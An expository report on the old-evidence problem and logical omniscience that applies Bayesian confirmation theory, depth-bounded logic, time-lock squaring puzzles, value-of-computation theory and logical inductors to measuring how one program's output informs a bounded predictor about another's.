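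Howson rejects the whole approach. Garber's reasoner must be certain of "if U then V" whenever that is a tautology, but may doubt "h entails e" even when h and e have exactly the same forms as U and V. Howson calls this "selective blindness". He adds that logicians can encode an entailment as a statement about whole numbers, so on Garber's account a truth of arithmetic confirms a theory of gravity, which Howson finds bizarre. His main objection is that physicists took Mercury's motion itself to be the evidence. Discovering the entailment may have raised their confidence, but a drug could also do that without being evidence for anything.

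The complaint about arithmetic has little force for computations, where everything at issue is arithmetic. A stronger objection is that Garber's reasoner must still be certain of every tautology it can build from its basic sentences with "and", "or" and "not". With a hundred basic sentences, it would have 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations of truth values to check. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, conclude that Garber has exchanged one idealisation for another. They also think he has misidentified the cause, because people fall short of omniscience when they lack the resources for reasoning, whatever language they reason in.

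Glymour knew of Garber's proposal before his own book came out, and partly agreed with it. He accepted that what matters is finding a structural connection between theory and evidence. But he argued that this makes the connection the interesting thing and the degree of belief "at best, epiphenomenal". The same objection could be made to logical information, which doesn't identify what connects the two programs.

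### Imagining that one had not known

The counterfactual reply keeps the fact itself as the evidence and says that e confirms h if learning e would have raised one's confidence in h, had one not already known e. Colin Howson defended a reply of this kind in *The 'old evidence' problem* (1991), and Garber assumes that some version of it will solve the ahistorical problem.

It is hard to say what else the person would have believed. Suppose a physicist tries to imagine not knowing about Mercury's anomalous motion. If she keeps the observations from which astronomers calculated it, she can calculate it again, but if she drops them too, she loses evidence about other planets. She must also decide what to do about Vulcan, the planet that Urbain Le Verrier proposed to explain the anomaly. The probability axioms do not settle these choices, and different choices can give different answers.

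Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, adds some awkward cases. If e had not been known, perhaps nobody would have thought of h. Or knowing e might once have saved the person's life, so that without it she would now be dead and have no degrees of belief. Xu, in *The Counterfactual Strategy in Resolving the Old Evidence Problem and Its Dilemmas*, also asks whether anyone could calculate the altered background beliefs, and whether the resulting notion fits what we mean by confirmation.

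The reply helps even less with the historical problem, because Einstein already knew about Mercury when his confidence rose. An account of what would happen to someone without the evidence does not explain why someone who had it became more confident. Pregel (2023) raises this objection to Jan Sprenger's proposal, which combines learning about the theory's relation to the evidence with removing the evidence.

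Howson later gave up on solving the problem with purely personal probabilities, which Mayo (2017) treats as a change of sides in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson*. Howson's 2017 paper uses an older, "objective" theory in which P(A|B) is the plausibility that B gives to A, whatever anyone knows. One can then compare how strongly general relativity and its rival predicted Mercury's motion without anyone having to forget that motion. This comparison is a Bayes factor, and applying it to two computations would again require a forecast under a counterlogical.

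Eells prefers to rely on memory. He distinguishes the event of confirmation, which happens once, from the status of being evidence, which e keeps afterwards because the event took place. The person really was ignorant of e at the time, so nobody has to imagine her ignorance. But whether e counts as evidence for a theory can then depend on the order in which she learned things. In Eells's example, a theory T starts with a probability of 0.5, which would move to 0.7 if she learned only E, to 0.9 if she learned only F, and to 0.8 if she learned both. E counts as evidence for T if she learns it first, because it raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7, but as evidence against T if she learns it after F, because it lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.8.

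Brian Skyrms suggested a version to Eells that avoids this. It conditions the initial probabilities on everything learned since except E, then compares the result with conditioning them on everything including E. In the example this compares 0.9 with 0.8, so E counts against T whichever came first. The equivalent for a predictor is to run P on Y with all of K, then again with X's output removed. The comparison gives a definite answer, but like logical information, it depends on what else is in K. It also doesn't help a coherent predictor that was certain of every output from the start, because such a predictor has no earlier state of ignorance to go back to.

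### Can a deduction tell anyone anything?

The other old problem is that valid deductions seem to say nothing new. Jago's *Imagine the Possibilities* sets out the standard picture, in which information rules out possible worlds. Someone who knows only that p or q is true is left with three possibilities: p alone, q alone, or both. Learning that p is false rules out two of them, and q is true in the one that remains. Telling this person that q is true would then rule out nothing more. The same is true of any valid conclusion from what a person already knows.

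Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure of information, which gives logical truths a score of zero, gives contradictions the highest possible score because they rule out every world. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this and described contradictions as "too informative to be true".

Jago argues that the zeros are unacceptable, because people learn from deductions. When Andrew Wiles heard in 1986 that Ken Ribet had proved a link between the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem, Wiles said he was electrified and knew at that moment that the course of his life was changing. In 1902 Gottlob Frege learned from a letter by Bertrand Russell that his system for deriving arithmetic from logic was inconsistent, although the contradiction followed from axioms Frege had written himself. Jago's third example, which is closer to the subject of computations, is the model checker, a program engineers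 use to find out whether a design can ever reach a forbidden state, such as two users opening the same account at once. The engineers run the checker because they don't know the answer, even though the complete design already determines it.

C. D. Broad called the lack of a justification for induction the scandal of philosophy. In the early 1970s, Jaakko Hintikka added that philosophers also had no good account of how deductive reasoning gives us new information, which he called the scandal of deduction. His own account uses two measures of information instead of one.

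Hintikka worked in first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some". He defined the depth of a sentence, roughly, as the number of individuals one must consider together to understand it. "Everybody admires somebody" has depth 2, for an admirer and the person admired. Any sentence of depth d is equivalent to a list of alternatives, which he called constituents, each describing a kind of world as fully as that depth allows. Some constituents are contradictory. The contradiction is visible in the constituent itself in easy cases, but in hard ones it appears only when somebody rewrites the constituent as a list of more detailed descriptions at a greater depth, all of which turn out to be visibly contradictory.

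Depth information gives weight only to constituents that are really consistent, so logical truths score zero, as before. Surface information gives weight to every constituent that is not visibly contradictory. A difficult logical truth rules out some of these, so it has positive surface information. Surface information therefore reflects what a reasoner has worked out so far. As the reasoner moves to greater depths, it finds more contradictions, and surface information approaches depth information as its limit. Nobody can calculate in general how much deeper the reasoner must go, because no algorithm decides which first-order sentences are consistent.

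The distinction between surface and depth information doesn't help with propositional logic, where a constituent is just a row of a truth table and every row is consistent. The two measures therefore coincide, and a propositional deduction adds no information by either. *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (2009), by Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi, objects to this result. Deciding whether a propositional formula is a tautology is believed to be intractable, since every known method takes exponentially long on some formulas. A reasoner who gets the answer has therefore often learned something it could not easily have worked out before.

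The depth-bounded logics that D'Agostino and Floridi proposed instead measure an inference's difficulty by how deeply it must nest temporary assumptions. At depth 0, a reasoner may reason only from information it actually holds, such as inferring B from "A or B" and "not A". At depth k, it may also suppose that a sentence is true, then that it is false, and keep whatever follows in both cases, nesting these suppositions at most k deep. For each fixed k, a computer can check the permitted inferences in polynomial time, although the work grows quickly with k. With no limit on k, the result is ordinary propositional logic.

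Take two programs, X and Y, that each print 0 or 1, and suppose a reasoner holds two facts:

1. X prints 1 or Y prints 1.
2. X prints 1 or Y prints 0.

It follows that X prints 1, but a reasoner at depth 0 can't derive this. To use either fact, it would need to know that one of the alternatives is false, and it doesn't know what either program prints. At depth 1, it can suppose that Y prints 1, and then fact 2 implies that X prints 1. It can also suppose that Y prints 0, and then fact 1 implies that X prints 1. Since X prints 1 in both cases, the reasoner may conclude that X prints 1 without assuming anything about Y.

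By Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, this deduction adds no information. If all four combinations of outputs are equally likely, the two facts together leave two of them and so carry 1 bit, the same as "X prints 1". In a depth-bounded logic, the deduction counts as informative because it requires a supposition. A harder version adds a third program, Z, and replaces the two facts with four of the form "X prints 1, or Y prints this, or Z prints that", one for each pair of outputs of Y and Z. Supposing a value for Y then leaves a problem just like the original one, so the reasoner must make a second supposition, about Z, inside the first.

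"Depth" has another meaning in *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023), where it limits how many layers of "she knows that he knows" an agent can handle. These agents still know every propositional tautology, so this limit would not make them ignorant about programs.

### Is logical omniscience a fair ideal?

The best-known argument for requiring omniscience uses bets. Suppose someone gives a complicated tautology a probability of 0.9. She should be willing to sell, for 95 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the tautology is true. A tautology is true in every possible world, so she loses 5 cents whatever happens. Proponents conclude that her degrees of belief are irrational.

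Ian Hacking's remedy, in his 1967 essay, was to count a world as possible for a person as long as she does not know that it is not actual. The ticket seller has not found out that the sentence is a tautology, so for her there is still a possible world where the ticket is worthless and she keeps the 95 cents. A calculation or proof can then change her probabilities just as an observation can, by ruling out worlds that were still possible for her.

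Skipper and Bjerring think Hacking's view excuses too much. He sets no general conditions on what a person must have ruled out, so nobody counts as irrational for an inconsistency they haven't noticed, however glaring. Hintikka's later proposal, which adds logically impossible worlds to the possible ones, leads to a similar choice. If the added worlds must obey some weaker logic, the reasoner is omniscient about that logic instead. If they don't have to obey any logic, the model allows someone to believe "A and B" and doubt A.

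*Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci 2018) explains why a compromise that requires only easy inferences fails. Every consequence in first-order logic follows by some chain of easy steps, so a reasoner that must always take the next easy step must eventually take them all. Skipper and Bjerring therefore tie the requirement to what an agent can infer with its cognitive resources. They want to model someone who can't prove the Riemann hypothesis but can notice that the boss's bicycle is missing, recall that she is generous only when she cycles to work, and put off asking for a raise.

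Many Bayesians reply that omniscience is an ideal that people can only approximate. Dogramaci considers two meanings of "ideal". An ideal could be a simplification, like ignoring friction in physics, which makes the work easier but gives no reason to accept any absurd results it produces. Or it could describe a perfectly rational person, who never breaks a rule of rationality. Dogramaci sees no such rule that requires people to calculate faster or produce every possible proof, so he sees no reason to think a perfectly rational person would be omniscient.

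David Christensen defends the ideal of logical omniscience with the example of Kelly, who is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and confident that she is near one, but not confident that she is in danger. This is clearly a failure of reasoning, and Christensen thinks that removing all such failures leads in the limit to omniscience. Dogramaci, drawing on Gilbert Harman's advice not to clutter one's mind with pointless consequences, answers that Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, but nobody needs to care about every theorem. Christensen also compares ideal rationality to ideal chess, which is beyond any living player. Dogramaci replies that a chess player has to move on each turn, whereas a believer can simply form no opinion.

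This last reply is not available to P, which has to return a forecast whenever someone queries it about Y. In that respect P is more like the chess player. Lack of interest in the question doesn't excuse P's avoidable errors, though running out of time can be a reasonable excuse.

Wolfgang Schwarz (2026), in *Logical omniscience*, questions whether failures of omniscience are ignorance. Suppose a weak chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend could explain the mistake by going through the replies one at a time, and none of the steps would be new to the player. Similarly, when Schwarz explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is, she already knew every fact he used. In his view, such people have all the information they need but fail to get it into a form they can use, so the problem is one of "access, not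 ignorance".

Schwarz therefore finds impossible worlds unhelpful. If the chess player gave some probability to a situation in which the move was safe, perhaps the opponent's bishop could not move in that situation, or its moving was no threat, but the player believed neither. Schwarz has more sympathy for fragmentation, the idea that a mind stores information in separate parts that it does not always combine. *Fragmentation and old evidence* applies this idea to Glymour's problem. Schwarz objects, however, that the models he knows are too crude, because people can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight. He would like a model that drops the assumption of instant access without depending on the details of how a particular mind works, though he is not sure one exists.

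His description fits Benson-Tilsen's predictor rather well. In the exclusive-or example, "Y = 1" already follows from the code of Z, so learning it rules out no possibility that the code left open and only saves P some work.

### What carries over to a predictor?

The obvious approach, removing the known fact, is harder when the fact is the output of a computation. If Einstein had forgotten Mercury's motion, he could not have recovered it by thinking about arithmetic, but a predictor P that loses "Y = 1" from its knowledge base K can recover it by running Y. An omniscient predictor does not even need to run Y, because its certainty about Y never depended on the entry in K. Removing an output therefore changes P's forecast only if P can't recover it in the time available, so this approach works only for a limited reasoner.

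The type of limit also matters. To keep a predictor from knowing Y's output, we have to limit the number of steps it may take. Depth-bounded logic doesn't do this, because its bound k limits nested suppositions, not steps. Since Y's running time is known, we could write out its whole run as a long propositional formula, with a variable for each bit of memory at each step. The starting state is known, and each later state follows from the one before it, so a reasoner at depth 0 can work through the run without supposing anything. It therefore knows Y's output, even if the run has a trillion steps.

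Even with such a limit, the physicist's problem of deciding what else to forget partly remains. Suppose K also contains the output of a program that runs Y and reverses its answer. P can recover Y's output from that entry in one step, so deleting "Y = 1" alone achieves nothing. Someone has to find and remove every entry from which P could recover Y's output within its budget.

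## How does limiting the predictor's resources bring dependence back?

Suppose P has a budget of t computing steps before it must answer. If Y takes more than t steps and P has no quicker way to find Y's output, P has to guess. Learning another computation's output may then let P work out Y's output instead. A well-known puzzle from cryptography shows exactly which budgets allow this. This use of the puzzle is original, as are the calculations below, except those credited to a named author.

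### A million squarings

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, looked for a way to encrypt a message, such as an auction bid, so that nobody could read it until a set time had passed. In their puzzle, Alice multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get a number n, and picks a smaller number a. The solver squares a, divides by n and keeps the remainder, then repeats this with each new remainder for a fixed number of rounds. The final remainder unlocks the message. Rivest and colleagues knew of no faster method for a solver who doesn't have p and q. Finding p and q from n takes far longer than the squarings if the primes are large enough.

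Alice has a shortcut because she knows p and q. T rounds of squaring give the remainder of a^(2^T) on division by n, and she can get the same remainder by replacing the exponent 2^T with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If p = 7, q = 11 and a = 2, then n = 77 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60. Dividing 2^(1,000,000) by 60 leaves 16, so a million squarings give the same remainder as 2^16 = 65,536, which is 9.

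Now let n be a large number that nobody has factorised. Y squares the number a 1,000,000 times and prints the last bit of the result, which is 1 if the result is odd and 0 if it is even. X prints the whole result after 600,000 squarings. Each squaring counts as one step, and reading X counts as none. Assume that P has no shortcut, and that its forecast for Y stays at 50% until it finishes the last squaring. The second assumption is reasonable because the puzzle adapts a pseudo-random number generator by Blum, Blum and Shub, which is designed to produce bits that look like coin tosses.

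| Budget t | Squarings reached without X | Squarings reached with X | Information from X (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 300,000 | 900,000 | 0 |
| 400,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 700,000 | 700,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 999,999 | 999,999 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

With 300,000 steps, P can't finish even if someone gives it X, because 400,000 squarings remain. With 700,000 steps, P fails without X but finishes with it, so X moves its forecast from 50% to certainty, a change of 1 bit by either entropy or KL divergence. With 1,000,000 steps, P computes Y by itself, so X adds nothing.

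X is therefore informative at every budget of at least 400,000 and less than 1,000,000. This range is 600,000 wide, which is the number of squarings X saves. In general, if Y takes N squarings and X is the result after m of them, X is informative at budgets of at least N − m and less than N. An early result, after 10,000 squarings, helps only a predictor whose budget is at least 990,000 and less than 1,000,000.

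The ranges also add up. Let W be the result after 200,000 squarings. On its own, W is informative at budgets from 800,000 to 1,000,000. If W is already in K, X is informative from 400,000 to 800,000. Together these make up exactly the range over which X is informative on its own. If X is in K first, W is uninformative at any budget, because P would start from X and would not use W.

### Why X helps a predictor that could compute it

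A budget of 700,000 steps is enough to compute X. When asked about X, P does 600,000 squarings and gives the right output a probability of 1. Yet adding that output to K still moves P's forecast for Y from 0.5 to 1. No coherent predictor could do this, since learning something it was already certain of would leave all its forecasts unchanged. P can do it because computing X leaves only 100,000 steps for the rest of the work on Y, which needs 400,000. P could have computed the output itself, but having it in K frees the steps P needs to finish that work.

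Limited time also makes the measure depend on direction. Suppose Y printed the whole final result instead of one bit. For a suitable n, X's output and the final result would each determine the other, and Shannon's measure would be the same in both directions for an observer who didn't know a. But working back from the final result to X means taking 400,000 successive square roots modulo n, which is as hard as factorising n. P would do better to ignore the final result and compute X from the start, so Y isn't informative about X even though X is informative about Y.

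The exclusive-or example works the same way. Suppose the two unrelated computations take a million steps each, and P has between half a million and a million steps for one of them. Benson-Tilsen's assumption about time then gives P between one and two million steps for Z. That is enough to run one computation but not both, so P is in the useful range.

If P were given p and q, the factors of n, it could use Alice's shortcut, which takes about 3,000 multiplications when n has 2,048 bits. The output of a program that factorises n would therefore be informative from about 3,000 steps up to 1,000,000. This range is wider than X's, although Y's code never factorises anything and P would need far more than a million steps to find the factors itself. The length of the range measures how much work an output saves in predicting Y, which can differ from the work needed to produce that output. This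 fits Benson-Tilsen's requirement that P use any reliable way to predict Y faster, but it would mislead someone trying to find out which calculations Y performs.

### When the help comes gradually

In the squaring puzzle, P's forecast changes only at the last step, but in a search it changes more gradually. Rivest and colleagues first consider, and reject, a puzzle in which the solver must find a secret key by trying every possibility. Suppose there are 2^40 equally likely keys, about a trillion, and Y prints the first bit of the message that the right key unlocks. Let X print the first half of the key. *I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) uses the same numbers for a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. Learning the first 20 digits turns an infeasible search through 2^40 combinations into a feasible one through 2^20, about a million.

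If each trial is one step, P finds the key within t steps with probability t/2^40 without X, and with probability t/2^20 (up to a maximum of 1) with X. Until P finds the key, its forecast for Y is 50/50, so the expected information from X, in bits, is the difference between these two probabilities. It rises to almost exactly 1 bit at about a million steps, then falls slowly to half a bit at 550 billion steps and zero at 1.1 trillion.

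As a counterpart to the rule about the length of the range, summing the information over all budgets gives the average number of trials that X saves, which is also about 550 billion. This holds whenever P's forecast jumps from an even split to certainty at some uncertain step, because the area between the two success-probability curves equals the difference between the two average finishing times. In the squaring puzzle, the area is 1 bit times 600,000 steps.

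### Which budget should we use?

A predictor with a single budget can miss a dependence in two ways, because it may be too weak to use X or strong enough not to need it. With t = 700,000, every computation that P can finish within t steps appears to depend on nothing. In puzzles like the one above, a longer computation appears to depend only on outputs that reduce the remaining work to at most t steps.

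We could instead set the budget separately for each Y, one step short of what P needs. In the squaring puzzle, a budget of 999,999 steps detects every intermediate result but gives each one 1 bit, so the result after one squaring scores as high as the result after 999,999. We would also have to know how many steps P needs. The running times that Benson-Tilsen attaches to computations give only an upper limit on that number, since P may have a shortcut.

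Another option, also proposed here for the first time, is to plot information against budget for the whole range of budgets. An unrelated computation scores zero throughout. X scores zero at first, then 1 bit from 400,000 to 1,000,000 steps, then zero again. The curve rises at the number of steps needed to work out Y after learning X, and falls at the number needed without X. An exact copy of Y would score 1 bit from almost the first step. A zero at a large budget would no longer look like independence, because the curve would also show that X helped at smaller budgets.

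The curve can depend on what counts as a step. Rivest and colleagues wanted to control real time, so they chose squaring because they knew no obvious way to split it among many computers. A key search divides perfectly, so a thousand computers finish it in a thousandth of the time. If t counts elapsed steps, giving P a thousand processors compresses the key search's curve a thousandfold and hardly changes the squaring curve. If t counts the total steps on all processors, neither curve changes.

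Clock time would be a worse unit, because computers keep getting faster. ScienceBlogs' *The top 50 unsolved encrypted messages* (2017) describes a squaring puzzle that Rivest published for the 35th birthday of an MIT laboratory and intended to last about 35 years. Rivest dates it to 1999 in a talk transcribed in diyhpl.us' *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. Two separate efforts solved it by 2019, about fifteen years early.

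Limiting P's memory instead of its steps wouldn't help here. Repeated squaring requires P to store little more than the latest result, so with enough memory for that and unlimited time, P would compute Y and have no use for X. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) reviews work that limits agents' memory by modelling them as machines with a fixed number of internal states.

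### Which predictor should we use?

Choosing the best predictor within the budget fails for a single computation Y, because some program just prints Y's correct output. That program takes one step and is always right about Y, and no other information changes its prediction. Halpern and colleagues describe the same problem for a person who must say whether a given number is prime. If the person chooses a program after seeing the number, the best program just prints the right answer. One remedy they mention is to make the person choose before seeing the number. MacFie (2017) concludes in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* that we can't meaningfully talk about uncertainty over a problem with only one input.

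MacFie therefore scores a forecasting rule over a class of questions and looks for the best rule that a computer can run within the resource limit. The resulting forecasts are conditional on the resources available, so extra computing power plays the role that new evidence plays in ordinary probability. If a rule is scored by its worst case, the best rule answers 50% to everything unless it can solve the problem exactly, so its forecasts never reflect partial information. If it is scored by its average, someone has to decide how often each question comes up. For the squaring puzzle, we could choose P before anyone picks n and a, and score it on random puzzles, but most programs don't belong to such an obvious class.

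Benson-Tilsen bases his hope that the choice of P would "wash out" in large cases on a comparison with Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction requires choosing a universal machine, which determines the length of each hypothesis's program and therefore its starting weight. But any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator. If the translator is c bits long, switching machines reduces a hypothesis's starting weight by a factor of at most 2^c, and enough data will outweigh a fixed factor.

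Whether the same is true of P depends on how the predictors differ. If a second predictor needs 5,000 extra steps to get started, X is informative to it from 405,000 to 1,005,000 steps, and the difference becomes negligible for longer puzzles. If instead it takes three times as many steps for everything, X is informative to it from 1,200,000 to 3,000,000 steps, so no budget makes X informative to both predictors. Making the puzzle longer doesn't help, because both ranges grow in proportion. The top of the range is 2.5 times the bottom for both predictors, so we could compare these ratios instead of step counts.

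Ratios won't help if one predictor has p and q stored. That predictor can compute Y in about 3,000 steps, so X is uninformative to it at practically every budget. In Solomonoff induction, a long run of data corrects a bad starting point, but Y has only one output, which is too little data for that. MacFie notes that a suitable choice of machine can give any one string almost any probability, and thinks a similar subjectivity may remain for forecasts about mathematics. Agreeing on a standard predictor would remove this subjectivity, and logical inductors are the best-known candidates. Information theorists have also defined measures relative to a restricted class of predictors.

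### Charging for steps

Many decision theorists penalize computing instead of limiting it. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea of accounting for computation back at least to I. J. Good and the economist Herbert Simon. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a theory of metareasoning, which is reasoning about what to think about. In *Learning to select computations* (2017), their definition of a computation's value is the improvement in the final decision that the agent can expect from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the penalty for all this computing. When no computation has positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

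We can apply this to the squaring puzzle with the stakes from Halpern and colleagues' prime-number example. A person wins $1,000 for naming Y's output correctly and loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, so guessing earns nothing on average. The table shows the best expected profit at different prices.

| Price per squaring | Profit without X | Profit with X | Worth of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
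| 0.05 cents | $500 | $800 | $300 |
| 0.1 cents | $0 | $600 | $600 |
| 0.2 cents | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| 0.3 cents | $0 | $0 | $0 |

As the price of a squaring goes up, the worth of X rises and then falls, just as the information it gives did. When squarings are free, X is worth nothing because the person can work out Y without it. When they cost 0.3 cents each, X is again worth nothing, because even the last 400,000 squarings cost more than the prize and the person guesses with or without X.

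Halpern and Pass call this kind of worth the value of computational information. In their example, the safe holds a secret number between 1 and 1,000, which is worth $1,000,000 to the person who learns it. Learning 20 digits, half of the combination, leaves every number as likely as before, so the standard value of information is zero. They then add a deadline of 2^20 steps and a penalty for missing it that cancels the prize. The 20 digits raise the chance of opening the safe in time from about one in a million to certainty, so they are worth almost the whole prize.

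Halpern and Pass say their notion is related to, but not quite the same as, Eric Horvitz's value of computation. Russell and Wefald's value also differs from the worth of being told X. At 0.05 cents per squaring, performing either the first squaring or the first 600,000, and then continuing in the best way, is worth $500. Their value therefore doesn't single out X, whereas being told X is worth $300.

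Agents often use a simpler rule, the myopic policy, which assumes that at most one more computation will follow. *Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that whenever this policy computes, the best policy would compute too. But the myopic policy can stop when the best policy would continue. In the squaring puzzle it never starts, because a single squaring costs money and changes no forecast. *Selecting Computations* also proves that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the price of a step. At 0.1 cents per step, the limit is $1,000/$0.001 = 1,000,000, which is the length of the puzzle.

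A predictor with a budget faces a similar problem, because it has to decide how to use its steps. In the exclusive-or example, P must work out that it should use them all on the computation whose output it doesn't have. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) reports that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, although imperfect methods can do better than none. Two good predictors may therefore use the same budget differently and give X different scores.

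### How much evidence does an algorithm's answer provide?

*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) starts from the logic of knowledge instead of decisions. In its framework, an agent explicitly knows a fact if the agent's algorithm answers "Yes" when asked about it. The agent can then know p, and know that p implies q, without knowing q. But some useful algorithms make mistakes, so Halpern and Pucella ask how much evidence a "Yes" provides for the fact.

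Halpern and Pucella use Michael Rabin's randomised test for prime numbers as one example. The test always answers "Yes" for a prime, and it answers "Yes" for a composite number at most half the time. They define the weight of evidence for a hypothesis as the probability of the answer under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of its probabilities under every hypothesis. One "Yes" therefore gives "prime" a weight of at least 1/(1 + ½) = 2/3. This weight is another form of the Bayes factor. A factor of B corresponds to a weight of B/(B + 1), so a weight of 2/3 corresponds to a factor of 2. Ten independent runs that all answer "Yes" give a factor of at least 1,024.

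The probability that the number is prime depends on both the weight and how likely the number was to be prime beforehand. If an algorithm answers "Yes" to 99.9% of true statements and 0.1% of false ones, a "Yes" raises a starting probability of 1% to about 91%.

Logical omniscience causes trouble here too. Suppose the number in front of Alice is prime. In the standard model of knowledge, she already knows that it is prime, so the weight for "prime" is 1 and she doesn't need the test. Halpern and Pucella fix the model by adding impossible worlds. In some of these worlds a prime number is composite, and the worlds differ in how often the test would wrongly answer "Yes".

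The repair gives a useful answer because Rabin's theorem supplies the forecast that was missing from the Bayes factor, which is the probability of a "Yes" if Alice's number is composite. If the number is in fact prime, "it is composite" is a counterlogical. Rabin's limit of one half holds for every composite number, so Alice can use it without working out what else would be true if hers were composite. Nobody has such a theorem for two arbitrary programs. Someone could estimate the error rate by running similar programs, but would first have to decide which programs are similar.

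## Do logical inductors supply the predictor that the definition needs?

Benson-Tilsen's definition of logical information assumes a good predictor but does not supply one. Seven months after posting it, he, Garrabrant and three other co-authors published logical induction, the best-developed theory of such predictors. A logical inductor gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences such as "program X outputs 1", and revises these probabilities day by day. They prove that a computable algorithm can do this while meeting a single criterion, from which they derive many good properties. Most of these properties concern infinite sequences of similar questions, whereas logical information concerns a particular X and Y. The applications of the theorems to logical information below are original to this report.

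### A market in sentences

An inductor works alongside a deductive process, a program that releases a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws any. The list for day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. This growing list serves as the knowledge base K. A sentence stating a program's output joins the list once n reaches the length of its shortest proof.

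Every sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the inductor posts a price for every share and has to buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents for "X outputs 1" means the inductor gives this sentence a probability of 75%.

The traders are also programs, and on day n each has a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n² or 50n³, to choose its orders. The orders can depend on the prices so far, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't cause a large change in an order. One simple trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper share and sells the more expensive one in proportion to the gap. It profits from the inconsistency without determining whether the sentence is true.

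We value a trader's holdings on day n in every world that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. A world is any assignment of true and false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on the day's list true. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings in these worlds never falls below some fixed amount but rises without limit. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof appears, the trader gains 50 cents a day forever and has risked only what it spent before then.

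A trader can also profit from sentences that the deductive process never settles. Suppose the process proves "A or B" but never proves either one alone. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 together and are worth at least $10 in every world consistent with what it has proved.

A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it, meaning that no such trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking a bounded amount. This weakens the betting argument for omniscience, in which a bookie may use any logical truth against the bettor, including one that would take a century to find. A logical inductor can still lose some money on a difficult tautology, as the ticket seller did.

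### How the algorithm sets prices

Prices and orders depend on each other, so there might be no price at which the orders balance. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A share in it would then be worth $1 at any price below 50 cents and nothing at 50 cents or more. If traders could buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above, no price would balance their orders. Requiring orders to change continuously with prices prevents this, because a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must place no order at some price in between.

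The balance is easy to calculate for a single sentence. Suppose that at price p one trader orders 0.9 − p shares, where a negative order is a sale, and another orders 0.4 − p. If the algorithm gives the traders weights of 1/4 and 1/8, their combined order is (0.9 − p)/4 + (0.4 − p)/8. This is zero at a price of about 0.73, the weighted average of the traders' estimates, 0.9 and 0.4.

With many sentences, the algorithm relies on a rule that raises each price by the size of the combined order for that share, or lowers it if the order is a sale, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the traders buy only shares that cost $1 and sell only shares that cost nothing, so they can't profit in any world. The algorithm closely approximates these prices by searching through possible price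 lists until it finds one at which the traders' combined profit for day n can't exceed 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Over all days, these profits total less than $1.

There are infinitely many traders, so the algorithm adds the kth trader on day k. For every whole number b, it runs a copy of this trader that can't lose more than b dollars, and gives that copy a weight of 2^−(k+b). If any trader could exploit the market, the weighted combination could too. But the combination never gains more than $1, so no trader exploits the market.

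The search through price lists is extremely slow, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The slowness would not matter much for the definition of logical information if the prices were the right ones.

### Learning that programs are related

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists, as one of the criterion's main consequences, that inductors outpace their deductive process. Suppose a slow program, prg, outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. The sentence "prg(n) outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down for each n, but proving it means running the program, which may take far longer than n days. The inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n still approaches $1. Otherwise a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly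 buying shares in these sentences for noticeably less than $1 and waiting for the proofs.

If no efficient trader can find a pattern in a sequence of sentences, their prices approach the frequency of true sentences in the sequence. If distant digits of pi are hard to predict, for instance, the inductor eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to each claim that such a digit is a 7. Its prices also come to reflect logical relations between sentences before it can determine which of them are true. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the seven prices eventually total about $3. Earlier methods from MIRI's researchers either matched such frequencies or satisfied a weakened form of the probability axioms, and a logical inductor does both.

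These theorems provide part of what the measure of dependence needs. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a second program, helper, such that prg(n) outputs 0 whenever helper(n) reports an error. The sentences "helper(n) reports an error" and "helper(n) reports an error and prg(n) outputs 0" are therefore always both true or both false, and the difference between their prices on day n goes to zero. The inductor's forecast that prg(n) outputs 0, given that helper(n) reports an error, is the price of the second sentence divided by the price of the first. If errors have a frequency of 20%, zeros have a frequency of 50%, and neither shows any other pattern that a trader could use, both prices approach 20%, so this conditional forecast approaches 100%, while the unconditional forecast that prg(n) outputs 0 approaches 50%.

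| What P learns about helper(n) | Forecast that prg(n) outputs 0 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| It reports an error | 100% |
| It reports no error | 37.5% |

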